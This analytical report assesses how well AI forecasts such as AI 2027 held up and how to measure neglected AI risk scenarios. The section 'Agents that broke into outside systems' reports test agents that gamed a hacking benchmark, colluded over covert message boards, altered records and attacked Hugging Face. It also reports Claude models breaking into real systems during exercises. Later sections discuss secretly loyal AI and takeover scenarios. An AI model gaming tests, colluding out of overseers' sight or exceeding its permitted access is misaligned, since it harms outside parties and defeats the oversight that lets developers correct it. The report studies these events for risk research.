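The group prefers the lower figure because people are most uncertain about how much ability a given amount of computing power produces, and the other measures track ability more directly. That is sensible, and the choice doesn't seem self-serving, since it makes the scenario look worse. But it has a large effect on the dates. The scenario's rapid phase begins 21 months after publication. At 84% of the scenario's pace, that phase would begin in about May 2027, and at 58% in about April 2028. The group's own calculation, at 65%, put it in late 2027, or mid-2028 after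 allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

Even on a single measurement, the forecast's score depended on which version of it was used. METR estimates the length of programming tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, with length measured by how long the tasks take people. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that progress on this measure ran at 104% of the pace in one of their group's models, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph the group had published, because the graph contained an error. In July 2026 they added that newer data put the overall pace nearer 75%.

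They judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. Some of these were easy, and they say that one passage, about written rules for a model's behaviour, was already true when they published it. Others were harder, including the prediction that specialised coding agents would start to change programmers' work while general-purpose assistants struggled to find users.

### Whether the risks came early

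An independent tracker has followed 53 predictions from *AI 2027* since about the time the scenario came out. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as only starting to emerge and 9 as not yet testable. How good this record looks depends on which predictions are counted. The share that was confirmed, ahead or on track is 51% of all 53 predictions, 61% if the untestable ones are excluded, and 87% if the emerging ones are excluded as well.

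The tracker found that most predictions about AI's abilities were behind schedule, while several of the risks had come early. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's makers. It learned to do this as a side effect of training in programming and reasoning. The tracker matches the model with Agent-2, a fictional system set in early 2027, and concludes that this risk arrived about a year early.

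The match is open to question. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the original timelines, compares the same model with an earlier passage, in which training Agent-1 to write programs also makes it "a good hacker". Agent-1 appears in late 2025, so on this reading the risk came a few months late. The difference is partly one of degree, since a model can be a good hacker without finding flaws in every major operating system. But testing whether risks are arriving before abilities requires matching each event to a passage before looking at the dates.

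By the end of the year, AI abilities no longer appeared to be advancing slowly either. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. In November, the whole group concluded that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Until then, Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at 50%.

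The November revision relies most heavily on METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the part of this acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. METR, however, would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7 for AI's part is close to 2 raised to the power 0.8, the result if AI caused 80% of a doubling. The same calculation gives 2.4 for the top of METR's range and 1.2 for the bottom, at which reality might still be behind the scenario.

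The same authors first judged that reality was moving at two-thirds of their scenario's speed, then nine months later judged that it was ahead on one central measure. Both results may be correct, since they concern different quantities. They show that a scenario's accuracy in its first year is weak evidence of its accuracy in the second, particularly when its main claim is that progress will accelerate.

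### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

*AI 2027* would deserve less credit for describing these developments if many people had expected them. The scenario can be compared with forecasts of AI progress to the end of 2025, which the website AI Digest collected from 421 people. The research group Epoch AI analysed the survey results with the AI Futures Project.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
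|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks to "high" | 30% chance | It did |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
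| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The crowd's forecasts were accurate for most of the tests of ability but, like the scenario's, were too high for SWE-bench Verified. The scenario was more accurate on revenue. It projected $18 billion for the leading company, while the median forecaster expected $16 billion for three companies together. But Kokotajlo and colleagues published several months after the survey opened, and revenue was growing so fast that a few months made a difference. Epoch AI also notes that the starting figure forecasters saw in the survey was outdated.

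The forecasters' worst misses on safety fit the tracker's pattern. They expected too little progress in hacking and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar risks. Epoch AI read some of the forecasters' reasons and found that several had assumed companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Others doubted that models could give non-experts much help in making a biological or chemical weapon. A 30% forecast is not a mistake just because the event happens, so the OpenAI forecast is weaker evidence than the hacking one.

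AI Digest found most of these forecasters through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a sample of the public or even of AI researchers. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction above 10%. They came from much the same circles as the readers of *AI 2027*. Their agreement with the scenario therefore shows that its expectations for 2025 were ordinary within those circles, but not what a bank or a ministry of health expected.

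### Agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined how it happened. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant each to work alone. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets may be impossible to break into in the way the instructions require. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed they could leave messages for each other in a software store they all used, and about 1,200 eventually joined in. Around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of those involved were copies of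 an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of a model OpenAI already sold.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Most joined the attack to learn how to fool this scorer. No such scorer existed, so they could have just submitted the answers. Many also helped the other agents when it did nothing for their own result, and some ruined their own chances of success in order to run an experiment for the group. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to sort these motives from very long records and could check only a small part of that work, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

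Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which versions of Claude had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them. In its assessment, Anthropic reports that each run involved a single copy of a model, which did not work with others or hide what it did. It kept trying to complete the exercise and tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. In July the company had treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on those statements. When researchers replayed the most serious case and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model still went ahead unless the evidence was unmistakable.

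Supporters of *AI 2027* soon argued that it had foreseen this. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, says that training AI to complete tasks would give it goals based on success at tasks, and calls the attack a perfect example. Before the attack, FutureSearch had picked out a passage in which safety staff find that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection.

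The table below applies the grades of anticipation to the passages discussed in these two articles and in the authors' own grading. Other scenarios may have come closer to what happened.

| Part of the incidents | Closest passage in *AI 2027* | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system attacks outside computers without a human attacker (Anthropic) | Agent-2 could hack into servers if it escaped | Described |
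| Hundreds of agents from separate tests join forces (OpenAI) | Agent-2 could make copies of itself | Named |
| The aim is to pass a test or complete an exercise | Training for success gives AI goals based on success, and Agent-1 hides a failure to get better ratings | Described |
| Agents give up their own chances to help others | None | Absent |
| The attack starts in a developer's own hacking test, with impossible tasks or an accidental internet connection | None | Absent |

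The scenario matches events most closely on the agents' motive. Astral Codex Ten's article appeared before the investigation and assumed that the agents wanted the answers, which was wrong in detail. The general argument still holds, because stealing answers and fooling a scorer are both ways to get a good result without earning it. The argument is less helpful in explaining why agents sacrificed their own results. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training some models to cooperate with other agents may have caused this, but the investigators did not look into it.

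The scenario is least accurate about setting, which would have mattered most to anyone trying to prevent the incidents. A security team that prepared for Agent-2 would have guarded against a model copying itself to other servers to survive, but would have had no particular reason to check whether the tasks in a hacking test were solvable, or whether thousands of test agents could leave messages in the same software store. Anthropic's staff had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier models, and the company does not consider the incidents a new kind of misalignment. Yet its tests before release "did not anticipate them", because it had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

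Digital Spirits argues that the incidents should have surprised nobody. Its evidence includes the AI-run attacks since November 2025 and Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had escaped a restricted test environment. These were useful signals of AI's capabilities, but the Chinese group's models were following attackers' instructions, and researchers had told Mythos Preview to try to escape. Neither case showed that a model would attack an outside company just to do better in a test.

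OpenAI had closer signals of its own. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 4 July their traffic overloaded the software store, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with the flaw that had let agents take control of the store, and moved to a fresh copy without the old messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, but the repair had left agents a way to communicate, and they set up the main message board the next day.

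### Tracking a path and finding a neglected one

Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate how fast events are unfolding compared with the detailed scenario in *AI 2027*, then adjust their dates. This is a reasonable way to learn about speed as long as events stay close to the scenario. But finding that events are moving at 65% or 75% of the predicted pace doesn't show whether the scenario left out an important event.

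Loose matching can hide such events. In February 2026, the American defence secretary declared all of Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain after the company refused to drop certain limits on the use of its models. A judge later blocked the decision. FutureSearch compares the declaration with a passage in which the government sidelines "AI safety sympathizers" inside the leading company. The political reasoning is similar, but an AI company that had prepared for the events in that passage would have thought about protecting individual employees, not about losing every federal contract at once.

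How neglected the scenarios' ideas were also depends on whose attention counts. Kokotajlo recalls that in 2021 "What 2026 Looks Like" seemed about right to people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic, but wild to almost everyone else. As a rough check, the reader who graded the essay scored its predictions from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 2 meant that experts already agreed and 3 meant speculation in line with a trend. The average correctness was 1.43, and the average of correctness multiplied by difficulty was 3.37. Dividing the second by the first gives an average difficulty of 2.4, weighted by correctness. Most of the essay's credit therefore came from ideas that specialists already held or could have reached by extending a trend. However, the reader was guessing in 2025 what experts had thought in 2021, and may have underrated the difficulty of predictions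 that have since become commonplace.

Kokotajlo's explanation is that the best way to make unusually good predictions is to pay attention to the right subject while others ignore it, and then extrapolate simply. If so, the essay is fairly good evidence that a scenario can bring a neglected subject to wider notice, but weaker evidence that writing one led him to the subject, since he was already following AI closely.

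By 2025 far more people were paying attention. One reader who had admired the earlier essay found *AI 2027* ordinary by comparison, a summary of what well-informed people already expected. Kokotajlo attributed perhaps two-thirds of that impression to how much readers had learned since 2021, and one-third to more cautious writing. FutureSearch's forecasters, who were also well informed, had found the scenario far-fetched when it came out. They and the reader may have disagreed partly because they were judging different parts of it. The scenario's events for 2025 were familiar ideas in AI circles, while its rapid automation of research in 2027 was a minority view even there and can't be checked yet.

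The existing reviews start from the predictions, and they often cover Kokotajlo partly because he did well. Like the study of military technology, they do not measure sensitivity, so they do not show how many of the important AI events since 2021 these authors missed.

The survey has a similar limit, because it scored forecasters on questions that other people had already thought to ask. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had finished third among its 421 forecasters. Before the investigation, she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted the answers to the test. She later wrote that she had been wrong about the scale, the messages between agents, their aims, their willingness to help each other and their efforts to alter the records.

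## Measuring neglect and the biases in judging it

A measure of neglect has to specify whose attention it covers, as the mixed reception of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay showed. Researchers have counted publications, staff, money and government plans, and have asked experts for their opinions, but the results often conflict. Counts of effort also cannot show how probable or serious a scenario is.

### Counting mentions

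*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a database of AI risks maintained by a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The team collected published lists and classifications of AI risks, called frameworks, and sorted the entries by type of harm. The database's March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, divided into 24 subdomains such as fraud, job quality and competition between developers. The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains.

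Two subdomains hardly appear in the 74 frameworks. Two frameworks (3%) mention AI welfare and rights, the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient. About five (7%) mention multi-agent risks, such as collusion between AI systems. Slattery and colleagues suggested that both deserved more attention. Four months later, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, so the neglect of multi-agent risks had been a real gap. This case is encouraging, though the team had named only a broad category and had not described how such an attack would start.

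The percentages leave out documents about a single category of risk, because Slattery and colleagues included only frameworks that cover AI risks broadly. A hundred new reports on AI welfare alone would therefore leave its figure at 3%. That figure is also based on so few documents that one new framework covering AI welfare could raise it to 4%, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine new frameworks. The database doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is.

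Counts of research papers include specialised work, but they depend on definitions. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025, nearly all from conferences on machine learning and language processing. Interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training together made up 72% of them. Catastrophic risks were almost absent. *Brainrot* (2026) counted more than 2,000 safety papers at leading conferences in the same fields in 2025 alone. The two counts must differ widely in what they treat as safety or in which conferences they cover.

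A paper's topic is also a poor guide to its purpose. A researcher who learns to detect hidden goals inside a model may be trying to prevent a catastrophe, but the paper will probably count as interpretability.

*Regulating AI* (2026) shows how much the apparent neglect of a scenario can depend on whose writing is examined. It compared reports by committees in American states with papers on human-computer interaction and related fields from the MIT database. The risk that AI might pursue its own goals appeared in 48% of the papers and in none of the committee reports. A scenario can therefore be a standard academic topic and still be missing from the discussions of people who would have to legislate for it.

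### What a low count can mean

A scenario can seem neglected when people are working on it under another name. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of AI ethics with that of AI safety. Only the safety papers used words for catastrophic risks, while concerns about software that manages employees appeared almost only in the ethics papers. Someone who searched for "loss of control" would miss the papers on that software, although they also deal with people losing decisions to machines.

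Outsiders can't count some work because it is secret or a company hasn't published it. OpenAI's staff were investigating their agents' overloaded software store in early July 2026, before outsiders could have known about this work. Armed forces and intelligence agencies publish even less than companies do.

A low count can also mean that people find the scenario implausible. Some of the 72 frameworks without AI welfare may leave it out because their authors doubt that AI systems can feel anything. If those authors are right, the low count is appropriate. To distinguish disbelief from neglect, researchers have to ask survey respondents separately how probable a scenario is and how much attention it gets.

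### People, money and plans

Staff numbers measure effort more directly than mentions do. According to the guide *How to make a difference* by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on socially useful careers, about 1,000 people work on keeping AI systems aligned and under control, and only tens work on many other AI risks. A few dozen work on the risk that AI lets a small group gain enormous power, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. As of September 2025, the organisation knew of one public round of grants for this work, worth $4 million, and additional private funding.

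These figures depend on who counts as working on the problem. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a forum discussion of an earlier headcount, the person responsible for the count explains that it included only people working directly on AI safety. It left out people still training for such work and the time spent writing about the problem, and support staff were a borderline case.

If 40 people work on extreme power concentration, the 1,000 working on alignment and control outnumber them 25 to 1. But some of those 1,000 check AI models for hidden goals or protect them from tampering, and 80,000 Hours recommends both as ways to prevent a seizure of power. If 100 of them do work that is equally useful for both problems, the ratio falls to 1,000 to 140, or about 7 to 1. Adding the judges, legislators and campaigners who resist ordinary concentrations of power would make the group working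 on power concentration the larger one.

Government plans can be used to measure preparation, but planners' rules limit which scenarios appear in them. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than once in 100,000 years, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The two-year limit would exclude a slow loss of human influence over several decades, however probable it was. In the United States, 12 of the Federal Emergency Management Agency's 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that planners derived from them.

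A plan's existence proves little by itself. Nobody could produce Britain's SARS plan, for example. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announces a project that has matched more than 1,000 AI governance documents with the risks they cover. This could show which risks have no rules. Finding out whether anyone enforces existing rules would take a different kind of study.

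Asking experts is quicker, and experts can consider quality as well as quantity. Mengesha and colleagues rated whether government capabilities would help in various AI crises and whether officials could use them in time. They judged governments less ready for a loss of control or a seizure of power than for biological attacks or cyberattacks that use AI. But they supplied the ratings themselves, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and say they consider the results tentative.

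Experts also tend to say the world is unprepared for nearly everything, as they did in the iKNOW project. A better survey might ask each expert to divide 100 extra staff among the scenarios, which would force them to choose. It still couldn't reveal work the experts had never heard of.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system trying to seize it. In their account, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work and taxes. If AI does the work instead, people lose that leverage. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could then use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make the loss harder to reverse. Eventually people might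 be unable to get even basic necessities.

The paper sets out six linked claims and supports them with economic statistics, historical cases and earlier research. Its review of that research shows that many parts of the argument were already old. The paper describes no horizon scan, expert panel or grid of drivers.

| Year | Author | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Nick Bostrom | Evolutionary pressures slowly erode humanity's potential or core values |
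| 2016 | Scott Alexander | Automated companies form a self-sufficient part of the economy |
| 2018 | Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz | Competition from AI makes basic necessities unaffordable |
| 2019 | Paul Christiano | AI pursues whatever people can measure, causing a slow catastrophe |
| 2023 | Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell | Competing companies hand control to AI until production no longer depends on human well-being |
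| 2024 | Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Smaller AI harms accumulate until some event triggers a collapse |

Judged by the grades of anticipation, Critch and Russell had already described the economic mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues say they generalised arguments that earlier writers had made about single systems. Their main addition was to explain how the economy, culture and the state could each weaken people's influence over the others. They gave the scenario a memorable name, which probably helped it spread.

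Scenario writing played some part in this history. Critch and Russell told their version partly as a story, and the economist Robin Hanson's 2016 book describes an economy of copied human minds. But these were individual thought experiments, not organised searches.

In August 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classified gradual loss of control by features such as intent and the number of AI systems involved, then drew a flowchart based on a disempowerment scenario that had already been published. This formal analysis may help people find places to intervene, but it didn't discover the danger.

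Attention to gradual scenarios grew quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* calls for more research on the problem while acknowledging great uncertainty about its likelihood. By August 2026 the scenario also had critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes a "new class" of gradual scenarios and cites four accounts dated 2025. One of these, by Kasirzadeh, is apparently a paper she first released in 2024, so counting by formal publication date makes the growth look more sudden than it was.

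### AI-enabled coups

In April 2025, the research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how people could use AI to take power. Anyone attempting a coup today needs help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. The report argues that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that safety tests fail to detect. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup or design weapons.

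This scenario also came from ordinary argument. *AI-enabled coups*, an introductory post by one of the report's writers, explains that the threat closely resembles an AI takeover, with a person in charge instead of a rogue AI. The post ends by illustrating an argument already made in the report with a story in which robots secretly loyal to the head of a government AI project surround the White House.

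Several parts of the coup scenario were already familiar. Forethought cites a 2023 study of how advanced AI could make a regime permanent, a 2024 experiment with AI models that hid their behaviour until a trigger appeared, and a long academic literature on coups. Three months before the report came out, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that the debate often focused on AI concentrating power among a few people. Yet the post calls coups about as important as AI takeover but "much more neglected". These claims can both be true, because the general worry about concentrated power was common but few people had worked out how someone could use AI to carry out a coup.

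The two scenarios show that people can draw attention to a neglected danger without a formal foresight method. But both are famous examples, so we can't tell from them how often argument succeeds. Nobody has counted the equally careful papers that gained no readers, or the convincing ones that were wrong.

### How selection distorts the picture

Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem easier to foresee once people know it. Readers who have heard of gradual disempowerment will recognise it in Bostrom's 2002 article, but readers in 2002 had no particular reason to pick it out from the other items in a classification of ways that humanity could fail. The table of predecessors is open to the same bias, because Kulveit and colleagues already knew what they were looking for when they chose those works. The MIT team's remark about multi-agent risks is better evidence, since they published it before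 the attack on Hugging Face.

A related problem is that people remember successful forecasters and forget the rest. Suppose 1,000 people each make five yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin. On average, 31 of them will get all five right. Journalists may ask those 31 what everyone else is neglecting, although the 31 know no more than the other 969. Kokotajlo's dozens of specific predictions are much harder to explain by luck, but nobody knows how many people wrote similar essays that readers have forgotten.

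Panels drawn from one community can make a shared opinion look like independent confirmation. Carl Shulman and Owen Cotton-Barratt, two researchers who study the long-term future, commented on both the disempowerment paper and the coups report. *New 80k problem profile*, a post about the 80,000 Hours article on power concentration, also thanks Cotton-Barratt, two authors of the disempowerment paper, and Tom Davidson, who worked on the coups report. If the people who know most about a subject all agree that it is neglected, that is closer to one opinion than to several, though it is still sensible to consult them. State legislators, who had other priorities, might have disagreed.

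Authors also have an interest in calling their own subject neglected, since it makes their work seem more valuable. *Brainrot* argues that people overlook the danger of losing skills to AI or becoming addicted to it. Its evidence is that only 10 of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 dealt with such threats. But psychologists and education researchers, who might be expected to study these threats, mostly publish elsewhere. The paper also checked a conference on fairness and accountability, where most papers were also on other topics. Having an interest in a claim doesn't make it false, and people often choose a subject because they think others have neglected it. Still, the count would be more convincing if someone with no stake in the answer had chosen the search terms and publications.

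Scenarios that nobody has written down are missing from every measure of neglect. The MIT team could report the 3% figure for AI welfare only because it had a category for it. Before July 2026, a table of AI risks probably wouldn't have had a row for test agents that give up their own results to help other agents cheat, and nothing in the table would have shown that the row was missing. Once a scenario has a name, people start to notice examples of it. Researchers can try to estimate how many scenarios are missing by comparing independent lists, but this doesn't show what the missing scenarios are.

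### The winner's curse

Even honest, unbiased raters will usually overestimate how neglected their top-ranked scenario is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. A scenario can rank first because it is neglected, because the raters overestimated its neglect, or both, so the top of the list contains more than its share of overestimates.

Suppose a team rates 20 scenarios for neglect on a scale where the average is 0. The scenarios' true neglect follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each rating contains an independent error with the same standard deviation. The ratings are then more spread out than the truth, with a standard deviation of

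√(1² + 1²) = 1.41

The highest of 20 values from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top rating will average 1.87 × 1.41, or about 2.6. True differences and errors contribute equally to the spread of the ratings, and therefore to the top rating, so the true neglect of the top-rated scenario averages only about 1.3.

If one point on the scale stands for a tenfold difference in neglect, the top-rated scenario typically looks about 400 times as neglected as an average scenario but is really about 20 times as neglected. Longer lists make the exaggeration larger, which matters for anyone who uses a language model to generate hundreds of scenarios. Among 200 scenarios, the top rating averages about 3.9, while that scenario's true value averages about 1.9.

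The remedy is to move each rating towards the average, which statisticians call shrinking:

corrected estimate = average + V ÷ (V + E) × (rating − average)

Here V is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of true neglect, and E is the variance of the errors. In the example both are 1, so the team should halve each rating's distance from the average. The winner's 2.6 becomes 1.3, which is right on average.

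When all ratings are equally unreliable, shrinking lowers the estimates but doesn't change their ranking. The ranking can change when the team knows some scenarios better than others. Suppose an obscure scenario has a rating of 2.4 with an error of standard deviation 1, and a well-studied one has a rating of 1.8 with an error of 0.5. The first shrinks by half, to 1.2. The second shrinks to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 80%, of its rating, which is 1.44, so it should now rank higher. Without the correction, obscure scenarios will tend to fill the top of the list because people know so little about them.

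Averaging more ratings helps if their errors are independent. With four independent raters per scenario, the variance of the average error falls to 0.25. The top average rating is then about 2.1 and that scenario's true value about 1.7, so the team exaggerates less and picks a better scenario. If the four raters come from the same circle and make the same mistake, averaging does not reduce it.

Nobody knows V or E in advance, but two teams could rate the same scenarios separately to estimate how much to shrink the distances. If their errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their ratings equals V ÷ (V + E), so a correlation of 0.5 would mean halving the distances. Shared prejudices would raise the correlation and make the ratings look more reliable than they are. The normal distribution is also an assumption, and a few scenarios might be far more neglected than it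 allows.

### When a rough judgement is enough

People don't need to wait for a precise measure of neglect. After shrinking, the top-rated scenario in the example is still well above average, and if the ratings are equally reliable, it is still the best one to examine first. A wrong guess costs little if the next step is cheap. Suppose a three-month study costs $50,000, and finding a truly neglected danger would allow preparations that save $2 million. The study is worth funding if it has more than a 2.5% chance of finding one.

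80,000 Hours largely follows this approach. It labels its article on gradual disempowerment "exploratory" and suggests that the best way to help is probably to understand the problem better. On extreme power concentration, it advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly. The forum post is similarly cautious about one part of that subject, how AI could stop people from understanding what is happening. Its author had found "surprisingly little analysis" and thought that little probably existed, but she hoped that she had just missed it.

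The argument is weaker when publicity or action can do harm. 80,000 Hours warns that discussing how a small group could seize power may give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble in which each side tries to act first. A study that costs $50,000 could then do harm much greater than the money spent on it.

The coups post argued that the neglect of coups would make a strong case for working on them even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A commenter also objected that a successful coup might end the race between AI developers, and with it most of the danger of an AI takeover. Suppose a coup would destroy 10% of the future's value and prevent an AI takeover that would destroy all of it. Anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover above 10% should then prefer the coup, and working to prevent it would do harm, however few people were doing that work.

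This calculation assumes that a coup would entirely remove the danger of an AI takeover. Others in the discussion doubted that, because international competition might continue and because using AI to seize power would give a disloyal system an excellent opportunity to take over. Some measures, such as checking AI models for hidden loyalties, would also reduce both dangers. But the objection shows why a high neglect score can justify a study more easily than a policy, since a government also needs to know what else a policy would change before paying for it.

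## Testing scenario work empirically

Most checks on scenario work began after the events. The person checking an old list already knew roughly how it had turned out before deciding what would count as a hit. A team can avoid this by setting the scoring rules on the day it publishes its scenarios.

Few teams test their scenario work empirically. In *APF Foresight Evaluation Task Force Report* (Gardner, Abdullah and colleagues, 2022), a task force of the Association of Professional Futurists estimated that 30% of members evaluated their work in 2021, and hoped to raise the share to 75% within three to five years. About a third of the obstacles that members named in a survey were a lack of time, money or organisational support, and another 10% were clients' lack of interest in the results. Only 117 of some 500 members answered, and those who ignored a survey about evaluation probably evaluate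 less than those who replied, so the true share may be below 30%.

### Fixing the rules in advance

Suppose a team publishes 40 AI scenarios on 1 January 2027 for the three years to the end of 2029. It should date the list and publish all of it, along with the candidates it rejected. Without the rejected candidates, nobody can calculate a base rate, which is why it remains unclear how much better than chance Britain's list of invasive species performed.

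Horizon scanners rarely report this much. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, drew up a 35-item reporting checklist for horizon scans in health care and tried it on 17 reports from their own institute, Britain's national scanning centre. Every report explained why the scan was needed and what qualified for inclusion. Only 38% gave a full search strategy, and none mentioned a protocol written in advance. Of the reports that could have listed the near misses they left out, 9% did so. The checklist is a prototype that nobody outside the institute has validated, and it has no item for comparing a scan's list with later events.

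Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues point out that some scans are confidential, so their protocols cannot be public. A team running such a scan, or one whose scenarios might inspire someone to cause harm, could leave a sealed, dated copy of its protocol with an outside body.

Each scenario then needs to be worded as precisely as the earlier wild card about banks, for example: "Before 2030, a grid operator or regulator reports that an AI agent's action cut power to at least 100,000 customers for an hour or more." The team should write down the expected mechanism separately, because a scenario can be right about the blackout and wrong about the cause. *Looking back from the horizon*, the consultancy Firetail's review of its own scans from 2014 and 2015, notes that a signal can also be right about a trend but wrong about its pace, its scale or the people it affects. A grading form with a separate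 box for each of these would record which parts were right.

Where possible, the team should give each scenario a probability. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with standard question formats, because a change of wording can move median forecasts by decades. They cite an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. AI researchers and skilled general forecasters both underestimated progress. By the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, but the general forecasters' were still too low. Results like these help a team decide whose probabilities to use. But tournament forecasters answer questions that somebody else has chosen, so a tournament can't replace an open list of scenarios.

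The RAND review also recommends that outsiders look for circumstances in which influential forecasts would fail. A scenario team could ask outsiders to test its scenarios in the same way before publishing them. The review is not systematic, and language models drafted most of its text under the researchers' direction, so it is more useful as a list of sensible proposals than as a complete account of what the field lacks.

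### What a public record looks like

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, already follows several of these rules. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, the report grades each one as a hit, a partial hit or a miss and gives a reason. It never edits the original wording. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses.

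The success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% if they count for half and 67% if they count in full. The choice matters even more for the ten predictions made in 2025, for which the rates are 20%, 45% and 70%. A team should therefore decide how to count partial hits before the outcomes are known.

The authors argue that a coin toss is the wrong comparison, because most of their predictions are about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. They are right, but they offer no better comparison, so a rate of 48% could be excellent or ordinary. They also grade their own predictions, as *AI 2027* does, and do not count the important events they failed to predict.

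In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A strict deadline is fair when grading a forecast, but in a search for neglected scenarios it would discard some of the earliest warnings. Graders should therefore check the predictions again a few years after the deadline and report separately any that came true late.

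At least two people who did not write the scenarios should grade them separately, and the results should include how often the graders agree. If they agree on only 70% of the scenarios, a difference of a few points between two teams means very little.

Finally, somebody has to count the important surprises that the 40 scenarios missed. A separate group that has not seen the scenarios should list the important AI surprises of 2027 to 2029, using incident databases, official inquiries and interviews with people who had to respond. The rule for what counts as important has to be set at the start, because otherwise the group may favour whatever was in the news.

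### The scores

With both lists complete, graders calculate precision from the team's list, as before, and sensitivity from the compilers' list of surprises. They also need two new scores:

lead time = date of the event − date of publication

gain = the team's sensitivity − the sensitivity of a baseline list of the same length

Suppose 10 of the 40 scenarios happen, so precision is 25%. The compilers find 25 surprises, and 8 of them match scenarios on the list, so sensitivity is 32%. The other two scenarios that happened were too minor or too widely expected to count as surprises. For a baseline, the team could ask an ordinary chatbot for 40 scenarios on the day of publication and file the answer unread. If that list matches 5 of the 25 surprises, or 20%, the team's sensitivity is 12 percentage points higher.

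Even that gain could be luck. Suppose 4 surprises are on both lists, 4 are only on the team's, and 1 is only on the chatbot's. If the two lists were equally good, each of the 5 surprises found on only one list would be equally likely to be on either, and the team's list would include at least 4 of them about 19% of the time. One list over three years is too little evidence to rule out luck. Ten teams using the same rules could learn much more.

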